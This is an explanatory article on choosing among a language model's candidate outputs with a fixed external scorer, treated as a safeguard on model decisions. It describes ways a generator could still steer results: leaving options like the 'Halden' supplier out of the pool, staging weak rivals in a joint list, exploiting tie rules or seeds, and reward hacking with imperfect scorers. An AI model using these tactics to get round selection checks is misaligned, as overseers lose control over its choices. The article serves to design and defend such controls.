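# Choosing among a language model's candidate outputs with a fixed external scorer

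## A model writes the options and a fixed program chooses

A language model can give many different answers to the same request because it draws each next piece of text partly at random. People can therefore ask for several answers, have an ordinary computer program score them, and release the one with the highest score. The model writes the options but has no part in choosing among them. Researchers have built such systems for mathematics, translation, computer code and robot plans, mostly to get better answers. In 2026 some of them also began to treat the choosing step as a safeguard that lets people limit what a model decides by itself.

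### Four versions of one function

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. For an empty list, the function should return an empty result. The programmer first writes a test program with ten tests (five lists of odd length, four of even length and one empty list), then asks a model for four versions of the function.

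| Version | What the code does | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list and returns one middle element, even where there are two | 5 of 10 |
| B | Handles odd and even lengths correctly, crashes on the empty list | 9 of 10 |
| C | Never sorts, so it is right only for the three lists that arrive already in order | 3 of 10 |
| D | Gives the right result every time, but reorders the caller's own list along the way | 10 of 10 |

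The program releases version D exactly as the model wrote it, and would have done so even if the model had attached a note recommending B. But D will break any other code that relied on the original order of the list. None of the ten tests checks for that, and a careful engineer might well prefer B with one line added. The number of tests passed is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the quality the programmer wants.

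The model in this example is the *generator*. Each of the four versions is a *candidate*, and together they form the *candidate pool*, whose size, N, is 4. The test program is the *scorer*, which is separate from the generator and gives each candidate a number or a pass/fail verdict. A *selection rule* then uses the scores to choose a winner. The rule might be to pick the highest-scoring candidate, but a complete rule also specifies how to break ties and when to return no winner.

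Sampling N candidates and returning the one with the highest score is *best-of-N*; *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to check solutions, uses the name best-of-k for the same thing. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives the formula, here with P for the pool and f for the scorer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in P} f(y)$$

The winner ŷ is the candidate y in the pool with the largest f(y). In the median example, f counts passed tests. When several measurements matter, f can be a weighted sum of them, with weights the designers tune beforehand on separate data.

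The formula picks a winner even when every candidate is bad. If the model had written four versions like C, the program would have released the least bad of them. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) distinguishes scoring from verification for this reason. Verification checks whether one output meets a stated goal, while scoring picks one of several outputs without guaranteeing that it is correct.

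### External, deterministic, frozen, blind

Words such as "independent" and "objective" blur together four properties of a scorer that can come apart:

- *External*: the scorer is something other than the generator.
- *Deterministic*: the same input always gets the same score.
- *Frozen*: its designers fixed the scorer before any scoring began, and the generator cannot change it.
- *Blind*: the scorer takes no account of what the generator thinks of its own candidates.

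The median tests have all four. Many working systems have only some.

An external selector may be probabilistic and may change over time. *Selection as Power* (2026) describes a system that picks which of several AI agents will handle a task. The selection policy sits outside the agents and operates under externally imposed limits. It gives each agent a probability of being picked, so two identical tasks can go to different agents, and its parameters change over time. The agents do not make the choice, but an agent's past behaviour may well affect the next one, which cannot happen with the ten median tests.

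Determinism is the property that people most easily mistake for the others. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters its output, and at zero the model takes the most likely continuation at each step. A *model judge*, a language model used to score or compare candidates, will therefore give version D the same mark each time at temperature zero, apart from small hardware effects. But the mark is still a model's judgment, and if the judge fails to detect the missing sort in version C, it will fail to detect it on every run.

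The same confusion can arise when a model supplies the scorer's inputs. *The deterministic-picker pattern*, a programming tutorial, says that a model asked to rate texts from 1 to 5 tends to answer 4 every time, which gives no basis for choosing between them. It recommends asking the model yes/no questions and adding up the answers with a few lines of Python, giving four points if the text fits the brief, two for concrete imagery, one for avoiding clichés, and so on up to ten. This spreads out the scores and lets anyone see how they were calculated. But only the arithmetic is guaranteed to be repeatable. The model still judges whether a text avoids clichés, and if the model that generated the texts also answers the questions, the scorer is neither external nor blind.

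A scorer can be frozen and have none of the other properties. Suppose a generator grades its own four functions at an ordinary sampling temperature, with its version and the wording of the grading prompt both fixed. Function B may win on Monday and function D on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed the set-up.

A blind scorer must also be external, because a generator that marks its own work cannot ignore its own opinion. Blindness does not guarantee anything else, such as consistency. Human reviewers who read the four functions with the model's comments removed are blind in this sense, but they may disagree with themselves a week later and may shift their standards as they read. Scorers that are external but not blind have long been used in language processing. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo used a separate model, fixed once trained, to re-rank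 the proposals of a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences). One of the features the second model weighed was the probability that the parser had given each proposal. Using that probability is sensible for accuracy, but it lets the generator's opinion influence the choice.

Scorers also differ in how external they are. Ramesh and Huang let a "configuring" model decide, for each task, which optional checks to use and how to weight them. It reads the task description but never the candidates, so it cannot tailor the scoring rule to favour one of them. Ramesh and Huang also require the model that drafts the candidates to be distinct from every model that configures or scores. This is because a model may favour its own outputs, and because the gap in understanding that produced a faulty plan can also produce checks that don't look for the fault. The requirement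 is only for separate instances, though, so two models of the same family may fill both roles. That guards against self-preference better than against shared gaps in understanding, because models of the same family are likely to share them.

### Other ways to settle on one answer

The alternative that takes the least compute is to use the first answer, which requires one generation instead of N and no scorer. In the median example, the programmer might get version A, which fails half the tests, or might get D straight away. How well this works depends on how often the model's first attempt is right.

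Another option is to let the generator choose. It can read its four versions and name one, or a program can choose using the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex code-writing model, tested the second method. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word) did better than picking at random. Picking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than random, perhaps because a total penalises every extra token and so favours short programs. The model's probabilities therefore give some information about quality, but not much that one can rely on without checking how to turn them into a score.

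The Codex paper also measured a ceiling, the success rate of a chooser that already knows the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour. This rate is called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples passes the tests. A programmer who has the tests when choosing, as in the median example, reaches that ceiling as measured by those tests, but one without tests must rely on a weaker signal.

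Asking another model to judge is appealing here because it can compare essays, summaries or travel plans, for which nobody can write a set of decisive tests. Ramesh and Huang object that the judge shares some of the generator's weaknesses, so their errors overlap. They also cite large audits in which judges agreed with each other and with themselves but were very sensitive to the order and format of the candidates. Because of that sensitivity, the judges' agreement is weak evidence of good judgement.

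Fixed programs have the opposite problem, because they are reliable but cover only what they were written to measure. A compiler can establish that code is well formed but not that it solves the problem, and a motion check can establish that a robot arm can follow a path but not that the path is useful. The choice between a fixed program and a model judge therefore depends mainly on how much of an output's true quality somebody can write down as a test. A test can capture nearly all of the quality of a function that computes a median, but very little of the quality of a condolence letter, which a fixed program would have to score on features such as word count.

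### From generate-and-test to selection as power

The division between generating options and choosing among them is much older than language models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), defined a problem as a test for solutions paired with a generator of potential solutions. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. They used chess to show why this is hard. The test for checkmate is simple and exact, but no known generator produces only winning moves, so chess programs generate many moves and rate them with proxy scores, which are approximate and often wrong.

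DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules, used the older method in its most rigorous form. Its generator listed every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms exactly once, within constraints that the chemist could state (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993, *DENDRAL*). A separate program, PREDICTOR, then worked out how each proposed molecule would break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts fragments by mass, and users could compare the prediction with the laboratory's measurement. In one worked session, the program reduced the possibilities for a compound of 12 carbon atoms, 14 hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom to 47 structures. The mathematics behind the generator included a proof of completeness, so a structure could be missing from the list only if a stated constraint had excluded it. A language model offers no comparable guarantee,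 so when it writes four median functions, nobody can tell from those four which fifth function it might have written.

Reranking brought the idea into language processing, with a statistical model in place of the exhaustive generator. The parser's first choice was often not the best parse on its own list, so Collins and Koo used a second model to rerank the list, with about 500,000 features of sentence structure that the parser could not easily use. This raised accuracy on newspaper text from 88.2% to 89.75% on the standard measure, cutting the error by about 13%.

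With large language models, the scorer became a trained model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one that a separately trained "verifier" rated most likely to be correct. With enough training data, the verifier improved on the baseline, a single answer at temperature zero, by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Its training labels were rough, because a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, even where the reasoning was flawed. The verifier was external and frozen during scoring, but it was a language model from the same GPT-3 family as the generator and very different from a program that counts passed tests.

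In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) moved the decision back to checkers outside the model. They proposed that a language model generate candidate plans and a bank of external critics check them. Hard critics test correctness, and all of them must approve a plan. Style critics, which may be language models, judge matters of taste. Any guarantee that an approved plan is sound comes from the hard critics, but the system can find only plans that the model generates. They argued for external critics partly because models were poor critics of their own work. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it rejected correct ones and did worse than without checking.

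GPT-4 produced a workable plan on its own in about 12% of cases. With an external plan checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it reached 82% on a block-stacking task and 70% on a logistics task. Models have changed a great deal since, so these percentages are of little use for judging current ones. Unlike in best-of-N, the checker sends back its criticisms and the model tries again, so the model can add new candidates and gets some information about the scorer in each round. In the median example, the model submits four versions and gets no feedback until the choice has been made.

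All of this work aimed at better answers. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the Santander banking group's AI Lab, gave a different reason for taking the choice away from a model. It defines selection power as the ability to influence an outcome by shaping which options exist, which of them reach the decision-maker, and how they are framed. A system with this power can obey every rule about permitted actions and still steer the result, for example by leaving acceptable options out of the pool (*selection-by-negation*). The paper's design for banks therefore assigns the roles differently from the median example. A fixed mechanism generates the pool, a "freezing" step closes it, the model only scores the options in it, and another fixed mechanism then selects one.

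A follow-up, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), gives two conditions for that arrangement to rule out selection-by-negation: the pool must be fixed before the model acts, and its contents must not depend on the model. Best-of-N with a language model as generator can meet the first condition in the sense that the pool is fixed before scoring starts. It cannot meet the second, because the model writes every candidate. In the median example, the model played no part in choosing D over B, but it determined which functions could be chosen by writing all four.

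## The selection procedure, step by step

Suppose the programmer in the median example had asked for one version at a time, shown the model each result, and stopped when the model judged a version good enough. The tests would have been the same, but the model would have strongly influenced the outcome. A careful run therefore settles everything that could affect the choice before the model generates the first candidate, and doesn't involve the model after it generates the last one.

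The pseudocode below covers one run. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a text. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

```
# 1. Fix the rules
record = scorer version, library versions, prompt, N,
         selection rule, tie rule
seed   = long random number          # only if the rule draws lots
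publish hash(record), hash(seed)

# 2. Sample
repeat N times: add generator(prompt) to pool

# 3. Close the pool
pool_hash = hash(list of the candidates' hashes)
publish pool_hash

# 4. Score, in a separate process
scores = scorer(each candidate in pool)

# 5. Choose
passing = candidates that pass every hard check
if passing is empty: winner = none
else: best   = highest-scoring members of passing
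      winner = tie_rule(best, seed, pool_hash)

# 6. Release
if there is a winner: check its hash, output it unchanged

# 7. Log
save record, seed, pool, scores, winner
```

### What each step closes off

The written record in step 1 prevents anyone who has seen the candidates from picking a rule that favours the one they like. The tie rule is the easiest part to forget because programming languages apply a default without warning. Python's `max` function, for example, returns the first of several equal items. That default does little harm if the four candidates came from four separate calls with the same prompt, since the model has no information about where each output will be placed. If one call writes all four as a numbered list, the model can influence which candidate wins a tie by listing it first. Asking the model to break ties lets it choose the winner directly, and ties are common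 when the score is the number of tests passed out of ten.

*Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) describes an experiment on rewriting sentences from software manuals. A model wrote three revisions of each of 60 sentences without access to any score, and the researchers finalized the revisions before scoring them. Rules written in advance then picked the revision whose "specificity" score rose most if the request was for more detail, fell most if it was for less detail, or changed least if it was for the same amount. Ties went to the earliest revision.

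Fixing the number of candidates, N, prevents the generator from controlling when the run ends. A generator with that control can stop after writing an option it favors and before writing a better one, even without seeing any scores. Discarding and replacing every unreadable output gives back some of this control, because the generator can get an extra draw by making an output unreadable. The simplest remedy is to count each unreadable output as one of the N candidates and mark it as failed.

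Once the program publishes the hash of the pool, nobody can add, swap or reorder candidates without detection. But a matching hash shows only that the list didn't change after the pool closed. If the generator received scores while the pool was still open, it could tailor later candidates to the scorer, and the hash would still match.

In step 4, the scorer runs under an account that the generator cannot use. It receives only the candidates, without any notes, confidence ratings or recommendations. The program that manages the run has to start the scorer, because a generator that calls the scorer as a tool could also fail to call it. This separation is weaker when a candidate can interfere with the scorer from inside, as computer code might when the scorer runs it.

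The model could still interfere after the choice if the winner is sent back to it for a final polish, because it could replace the winner with anything. Comparing the winner's hash with the stored one detects any change. In the median example, adding one line to version B would create a fifth candidate that no test has examined, and it would need a new run. Even automatic tidying, such as changing line endings, should be done before the pool closes.

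The log has to contain the losing candidates and the individual test results as well as the winner. An outsider can then check the selection rule by repeating the choice from the stored scores, or check the scores too by running the scorer again on the stored candidates. Neither check requires the generator to write the same four functions again. The log also has to include runs whose winner nobody used. Otherwise an operator could repeat the procedure twenty times and show only the run that gave the result they wanted.

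### Drawing lots that nobody can steer

Some selection rules use chance, either only to break ties or for every choice. In the banking design of de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, a weighted lottery makes the final selection so that the model cannot force one outcome. A computer's random draw usually starts from a number called the *seed*, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out the draw in advance. A generator with access to the seed can arrange its candidates to win. An operator who picks the seed after seeing the scores can try different seeds until the preferred candidate wins.

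The remedy, called *commit–reveal*, comes from a problem the computer scientist Manuel Blum addressed in 1981, which was how two people who do not trust each other can toss a coin over the telephone. One person commits to a hidden value in a form that cannot be changed later, and reveals it only after the other has called heads or tails. In a selection run, the operator commits to a seed by publishing its hash, the generator submits its pool, and the operator reveals the seed after scoring. Anyone can then hash the revealed seed and check that it matches the published hash.

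Suppose versions B and D had both passed all ten tests, and the tie rule adds two digits, one chosen by the operator and one that the program takes from the pool's hash. B wins if the sum is even, and D wins if it is odd. The operator commits to 7, the pool's digit is 4, and D wins because the sum is 11. If the generator had had access to the 7, it could have reworded a comment in its code until the pool's digit was odd, and B would have won. The operator could also have made B win by choosing 8 after seeing the 4. The commitment prevents both kinds of manipulation because each digit is fixed without access to the other.

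A real seed must be much longer than one digit. Anyone could hash the digits from 0 to 9 and find the 7 by comparing the results with the published hash, so practical schemes use random numbers of at least 128 bits, and use each only once. The operator still learns the result first and may refuse to reveal a seed that produces an unwelcome winner. Logging every missing reveal as a failed run makes such refusals visible, and having an outside party hold the seed prevents the operator from withholding it.

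De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz write the required order as

$$\text{commit}(E) \prec \text{score}(A) \prec \text{reveal}(E)$$

where E is randomness from an external source, A is the AI agent and ≺ means "comes before". The model does the scoring in their design, so it must not know the draw while it scores. They also tested the system with the randomness exposed to that model. On average, their scripted attacks succeeded at the same rate, 0.453, with the randomness hidden or exposed. This is only weak evidence that hiding it is unnecessary, because the one attack aimed at the randomness merely alternated the scale of its scores from run to run, which does not require knowing the seed.

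### What breaks repeatability

Outsiders can use a log to check the scores only if rerunning the scorer gives the same scores. Ordinary software often gives different results when rerun, even when it contains no language model.

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the clock, the network or which of two parallel tasks finishes first. In the median example, one false failure would lower D's score from 10 to 9, tying it with B, and a rule that gives ties to the earlier candidate would then release B. Designers can detect much of this flakiness by running the tests many times on a function known to be correct. It is best to do this before the run, while they can still repair the scorer.

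Time limits can have the same effect. A function that takes 1.9 seconds on an idle machine will fail a two-second limit on a busy one. If the candidates run at the same time on one machine, a slow candidate can make others fail. Running them one at a time helps, and so does limiting the number of instructions they execute instead of their running time.

Rounding can also change which candidate wins. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of addition can change the sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two candidates with equal weighted scores may therefore tie on one machine but not on another that adds the parts in a different order. Whole-number scores, such as counts of passed tests, avoid the problem.

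The libraries a scorer uses can change even when the scorer's own code does not. A common protection is a container, which packages a program with exact versions of everything it needs. However, a container does not ensure that the trained model inside it is the one originally published. D'Antonio and colleagues ran both of their specificity scorers in containers, but the trained model from the second scorer's original 2019 publication was no longer available, so they used a later version from the original researchers' code repository. On three collections of text, its scores correlated with the reference ratings at only 0.26 to 0.61, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 in the original publication. A log entry with only the scorer's name would not show which version was used.

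That scorer also adapts to each new collection of text, and part of the adaptation uses unseeded random numbers. D'Antonio and colleagues therefore ran the adaptation three times. With one generator's revisions, the resulting scorers picked 46, 45 and 45 suitable revisions out of 60; with another generator's, they picked 34, 34 and 36. Although the totals are close, the scorers may still have picked different revisions for the same sentence. Anyone who wants repeatable choices from such a scorer has to adapt it once, save the result and record the saved version's hash.

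A model judge hosted on a company's servers is even harder to keep constant, because the company can replace the model without changing its name. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this. Requesting a dated version does, until the company withdraws that version. If users store every reply from the judge, others can still reproduce the selection after that, but they cannot test whether the judge would give the same replies again.

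### ADKO: a model proposes experiments and a formula picks one

In *ADKO*, Rillo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used several of these precautions in a system for planning experiments. They simulated four chemistry laboratories, each restricted to a different solvent, that searched for the conditions giving the highest yield in the same type of reaction. They took the yields from a catalogue of measurements covering about 3,700 combinations of conditions instead of running real experiments.

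In each round, a language model proposes up to ten recipes for a laboratory, each with a stated purpose and a one-line reason. The model never gives a numeric score. A program removes duplicates, recipes that break the solvent restriction and recipes that the laboratory has already tried. It then adds random recipes until the pool holds ten, so the model cannot shrink the pool by proposing fewer. A fixed formula scores all ten:

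$$R = \mu + \beta\sigma + \lambda G - \gamma\Lambda$$

Here μ is the yield predicted from the laboratory's own results, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, G measures similarity to the other laboratories' successes, and Λ measures similarity to their failures. The weights β, λ and γ are set beforehand. The laboratory runs the recipe with the highest R.

The formula does not use the purpose the model assigns to each recipe. The prompt required half of the proposals to explore little-tested regions, but these made up only 32% of the model's recipes that the formula selected over 40 repetitions of the experiment. Recipes that stayed close to known successes made up 30% of the proposals and 53% of the selections.

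To make runs repeatable, every call goes to one dated version of the model at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and a small database stores the reply to each prompt. Rillo and colleagues state that a rerun with identical inputs reproduces the exact sequence of selections, although elsewhere they call their comparisons "semi-reproducible". The random recipes that fill up the pool need their own recorded seed, because storing the model's replies does not make those recipes repeatable.

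ADKO's scorer is fixed only within a round. Its formula never changes, but each new result updates the predictions that go into it, and the model helped choose the experiments that produced those results. The model also affects the selection by leaving candidates out. When each laboratory had its own solvent, the system with the model matched or beat the best rival methods that didn't share data centrally, which scored the whole catalogue in every round. When all four laboratories searched the same space, the system with the model was the weakest method tested, though the same formula did very well when applied to the whole catalogue.

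### Who may change the scorer, and when

Scorers contain mistakes, so somebody has to be able to change them. The ten median tests let through a function that reorders the caller's list, and if the tests were frozen for good, that mistake could never be fixed. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, acknowledges that a system built to satisfy its rules will satisfy a flawed rule as dependably as a sound one.

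Zhang's Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF) keeps engineering rules in a file that AI agents and ordinary users cannot alter while the system is running. Relaxing a rule requires a change board's approval, which leaves a record of the decision. Each rule is a Python expression that evaluates to true or false, and the managing program applies the rules to every output, so the model cannot skip a check or override its result. Like the planning system of Kambhampati and colleagues, CAAF sends errors back for another try instead of choosing among N candidates, but its change controls would work equally well for a best-of-N scorer.

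Before a rule file is used, an automatic procedure runs it on some designs known to be good and some known to be bad. If a bad design passes, people have to review the file. In the median example, version D would be a useful known-bad case because it passes the ten tests, so the programmer would see that an eleventh is needed.

A frozen file causes the most difficulty when no answer can satisfy it. In one of Zhang's test problems, a self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts the range of its sensors to 30 metres, and the model must choose a speed for the car to reach within five seconds. The car can stop within 30 metres only if it slows to 55 km/h or less, but it must stay at 84 km/h or more to avoid braking too sharply for the traffic behind. CAAF, running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, reported the contradiction in all 30 runs. The larger GPT-4o, working alone and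 without a hint that the task might be impossible, reported it in none of its 30 runs. Both models date from 2024, so we can infer little from this comparison about what current models can do alone.

CAAF then gives a person several options, such as handing control to the driver, allowing harder braking or fitting better sensors. If the person chooses harder braking, an AI agent rewrites the rule to raise the braking limit from 2.0 metres per second squared to the minimum needed, which Zhang gives as 3.6. The exact figure is slightly above 3.61, so a limit of 3.6 would still reject 55 km/h.

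The rounding is minor, but it shows why approving "harder braking" is different from approving the formula that implements it. Models also diagnose the conflict and word the options in the earlier stages. The person makes the final decision but depends on a model for the options, much as a scorer depends on the generator for its candidates. It would be safer to show the approver the exact line that will change and to test the new file on the same known-good and known-bad cases as the old one.

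The timing of a change matters as much as who makes it. Suppose the programmer looks at the four median functions, prefers B, and adds an eleventh test that checks whether a function leaves the caller's list unchanged. B passes and D fails, so both now have 10 out of 11, and if ties go to the earlier candidate, B wins. The test is a good one, but a reader can't tell from the log whether the programmer added it to correct an oversight or to get B. Making a rule stricter can therefore steer the result, as can relaxing one, which is the danger Zhang concentrates on.

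The safest policy is to apply any change to the scorer from the next run, with newly sampled candidates. If the scorer's mistake is too serious to ignore, the operator ends the current run without choosing a winner. The new run requires another N generations, which take little computation for four short functions but a lot for four long research reports. If that is too much, the operator can rescore the old pool with the corrected scorer, provided that the log keeps both sets of scores and records that the change came after the candidates could be viewed.

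A model may still help improve a scorer under this policy. For instance, it can suggest an eleventh test, as long as someone else decides whether to adopt it and the test applies only to later pools. A programmer working alone has no change board, but can publish the hash of the test file before asking for the first function. Others can then detect a later change to the tests, although the hash does not prevent one.

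## How much influence the model keeps over the result

A frozen selection step removes one kind of influence completely. Write P for the closed pool with its candidates in a fixed order, f for the scorer, r for the selection rule and s for the seed, if the rule draws lots. The winner w is then

$$w = r(P, f, s)$$

and the generator's opinion of its own candidates appears nowhere on the right-hand side. Two generators that submitted the same four median functions would get the same winner, even if one preferred B and the other preferred D. A candidate may contain a plea for its own selection, but the plea counts only if the scorer reads it and awards points for it.

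This guarantee takes the pool of candidates as given, but the generator writes that pool. A generator biased toward B can write B carefully and never write D. The generator's control over the result depends on how many candidates the program requests and how it requests them.

### The most that a choice among N can change

Suppose the program draws N candidates in separate calls with the same prompt, so that each is an independent sample. Let p be the probability that one call produces a particular output. All N calls miss that output with probability (1−p)^N, and an output that is missing from the pool cannot win. Therefore

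$$\Pr(\text{output wins}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

The last step holds because the probability that at least one of N events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With N = 8, an output that the generator produces 0.1% of the time is selected at most about 0.8% of the time, and one that it produces 10% of the time is selected at most about 57% of the time. These limits hold even if the scorer ranks the output above all others.

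The calculation also works for a class of outputs, with p as the probability that one call produces any member of the class. If the class is "acceptable answers", then 1−(1−p)^N is the *coverage*, the chance that the pool holds at least one acceptable candidate. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that with a perfect checker, coverage is also the success rate of best-of-N. Reaching 95% coverage takes 29 calls if one call in ten gives an acceptable answer, and 2,995 if one in a thousand does. The limit also applies to bad outputs. If 0.1% of the generator's functions contain a flaw that the scorer rewards, best-of-8 returns such a function at most 0.8% of the time.

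The choice can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. Naming one of eight candidates takes three bits, and naming one of N takes log₂ N. (A rule that can also return no winner has nine possible results for eight candidates, or 3.17 bits.) Everything else in the released text comes from the generator. Three bits may matter far more when the eight candidates include both an approval and a refusal of a loan than when they are all wordings of the approval.

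A finer measure compares what the whole system releases with what the generator would have released alone. Let g(y) be the probability that a single call produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the system releases y after selection. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

$$D(q\,\|\,g)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{g(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs released after selection and the model's own outputs is the average, over released outputs, of the logarithm of a ratio: the output's probability with selection divided by its probability without it. The divergence is zero if selection leaves these probabilities unchanged. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

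We can find how large the divergence can be for best-of-N by laying every possible output along a line from 0 to 1 in increasing order of score, giving each a length equal to its probability. One call to the model picks a random point on the line. Best-of-N picks N random points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies to the left of a position u when all N points do, which has probability u^N. If no two outputs have the same score, an output that stretches from a to b is therefore selected with probability b^N − a^N.

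This formula shows how much the scorer can change the chances of an output the generator does write. With N = 8, an output the generator writes 10% of the time wins 57% of the time if it has the highest score. If it sits exactly in the middle of the line, it wins 0.7% of the time, and if it has the lowest score, it wins about once in a hundred million runs.

The u^N rule also gives the divergence. The winning point has density Nu^(N−1) along the line, while a single call has density 1 everywhere, and comparing the two gives

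$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats. Since e^1.20 is about 3.3, a typical released output is roughly 3.3 times as likely with selection as under the generator alone.

Researchers had commonly quoted this expression as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Each real output takes up a stretch of the line instead of a single point, and merging points into stretches can only reduce the divergence. In the paper's simplest example, a generator has two equally likely outputs. The divergence for best-of-8 is then 0.67 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, for any N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to models with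 continuous outputs.

The table gives all three limits for independent samples. The middle columns show the maximum chance that an output is selected if the model produces it with the stated probability on each call.

| N | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | Bits in the choice | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 34% | 2 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 3 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 6.6 | 3.62 |

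Going from 8 candidates to 100 takes more than twelve times as many calls and adds only 2.4 nats. It may also do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that with an imperfect scorer, true quality can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows.

Beirami and colleagues consider a small divergence desirable because selection then preserves most of the model's abilities, and most of its safety if it was safe to begin with. For people who use selection to restrain a model they don't trust, the same small divergence is a drawback, because the selected outputs stay close to what the model would normally produce, including its bad behavior.

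### Options that never reach the pool

A model can influence the result by leaving a candidate out, because a fixed scorer can only choose among the outputs the model produces. Suppose a company asks a model for eight supplier proposals, and a program picks the cheapest one that meets the delivery date. Of all the possible suppliers, a small firm called Halden is the cheapest that does. If the model names Halden in 10% of its samples, Halden wins 57% of the time. If the model names it in 0.1% of samples, Halden wins 0.8% of the time. If the model never names it, Halden never wins, however many proposals the company asks for. The omission need not be deliberate, since Halden may simply be rare in the text the model learned from.

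The company can hardly tell from the log of a single run that the model is leaving out Halden. All eight proposals look reasonable, the program applied its rule correctly, and even if the model proposed Halden in 10% of calls, Halden would be missing from 43% of pools of eight. Drawing many samples can reveal the omission, since an option with a 1% chance per call appears at least once in 300 calls about 95% of the time. But someone has to know that Halden exists to search for it.

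A rare option is also harder to pick out when the scorer makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit that applies to every method of sampling from a generator and scoring the results, with any amount of computation. Suppose the ideal system always returned one particular response, which the generator writes with probability p, and let ε be the scorer's typical error on the generator's outputs (the root of the average squared error). In the worst case, any method falls short of the ideal by at least

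$$\frac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{1/p}$$

If the generator writes a response 1% of the time and the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. This is a worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better.

### Ten samples, three or four answers

A scorer has little to choose from if most of the candidates say the same thing. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 open-ended questions to six models and sampled ten answers to each question separately from each model at temperature 1.0. They then had another model group answers together if a user who had seen one would learn nothing new from the others. Out of ten answers, GPT-6-Sol produced 3.67 distinct ones on average, and Gemini 3.7 Flash produced 2.30. Ordinary questions may produce even fewer, because the researchers kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in a trial.

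Specifying one of ten candidates takes 3.3 bits, but specifying one of 3.67 distinct answers takes only about 1.9. The remaining bits distinguish versions of the same answer. Choosing between versions can still be useful for code, where two versions of one method may differ by a bug, but it does little to limit what the model decides.

Many assistants now add stored notes about the user to every prompt, which narrows the pool further. Across five memory systems, Tan and colleagues found 25% fewer distinct answers on average than with no memory. In about 34% of cases, all ten samples were effectively the same answer, compared with 6% without memory. Putting the user's full past conversations into the prompt had little effect on average, so the narrowing seems to come mostly from how memory systems condense and retrieve preferences. An operator who wants a varied pool can leave these notes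 out of the generator's prompt and use the scorer to check the user's requirements.

Independent samples can repeat answers without invalidating the coverage formula, as long as p refers to the whole group of equivalent answers, but the formula fails when samples depend on each other. Suppose a model first picks one of two methods at random, and then eight calls each write out that method. If only one method works, each candidate has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and the formula gives a coverage of 99.6%. But all eight candidates succeed or fail together, so the pool's effective size for coverage is one, and the true coverage is 50%.

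### Candidates written together or apart

A generator that writes all eight candidates in one reply can take the earlier ones into account as it writes the rest. It can therefore write one strong proposal for the supplier it favours and seven others that are late or too expensive. The program then applies a sound rule and picks the strong one. This requires only rough information about what the scorer rewards, which the task description often provides.

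Separate calls make such staging harder. In a joint list of eight, the generator can guarantee that its favourite appears while using only one place. With independent samples, a 99% chance of appearing requires the generator to write the favourite in about 44% of calls, so three or four of the eight candidates will usually be the same, which anyone reading the log can see. Each call also risks producing a strong rival, because no call has access to the others.

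Separate calls don't remove the problem, though, because a model with a consistent habit of describing one supplier well and the others badly will do so in every call without coordination. The program must also prevent the calls from sharing notes or files through which one could influence another.

The model regains some of this control if the scorer rates candidates against each other. In one method from Chen and colleagues, a model compares candidates in pairs, and each candidate's score is its average win rate against others in the same pool. They sample the candidates independently, but a generator that wrote the whole pool in one reply could favour one candidate by adding weak options that lose to it but beat its main rival. A scorer that grades each candidate alone, like the ten median tests, does not have this weakness.

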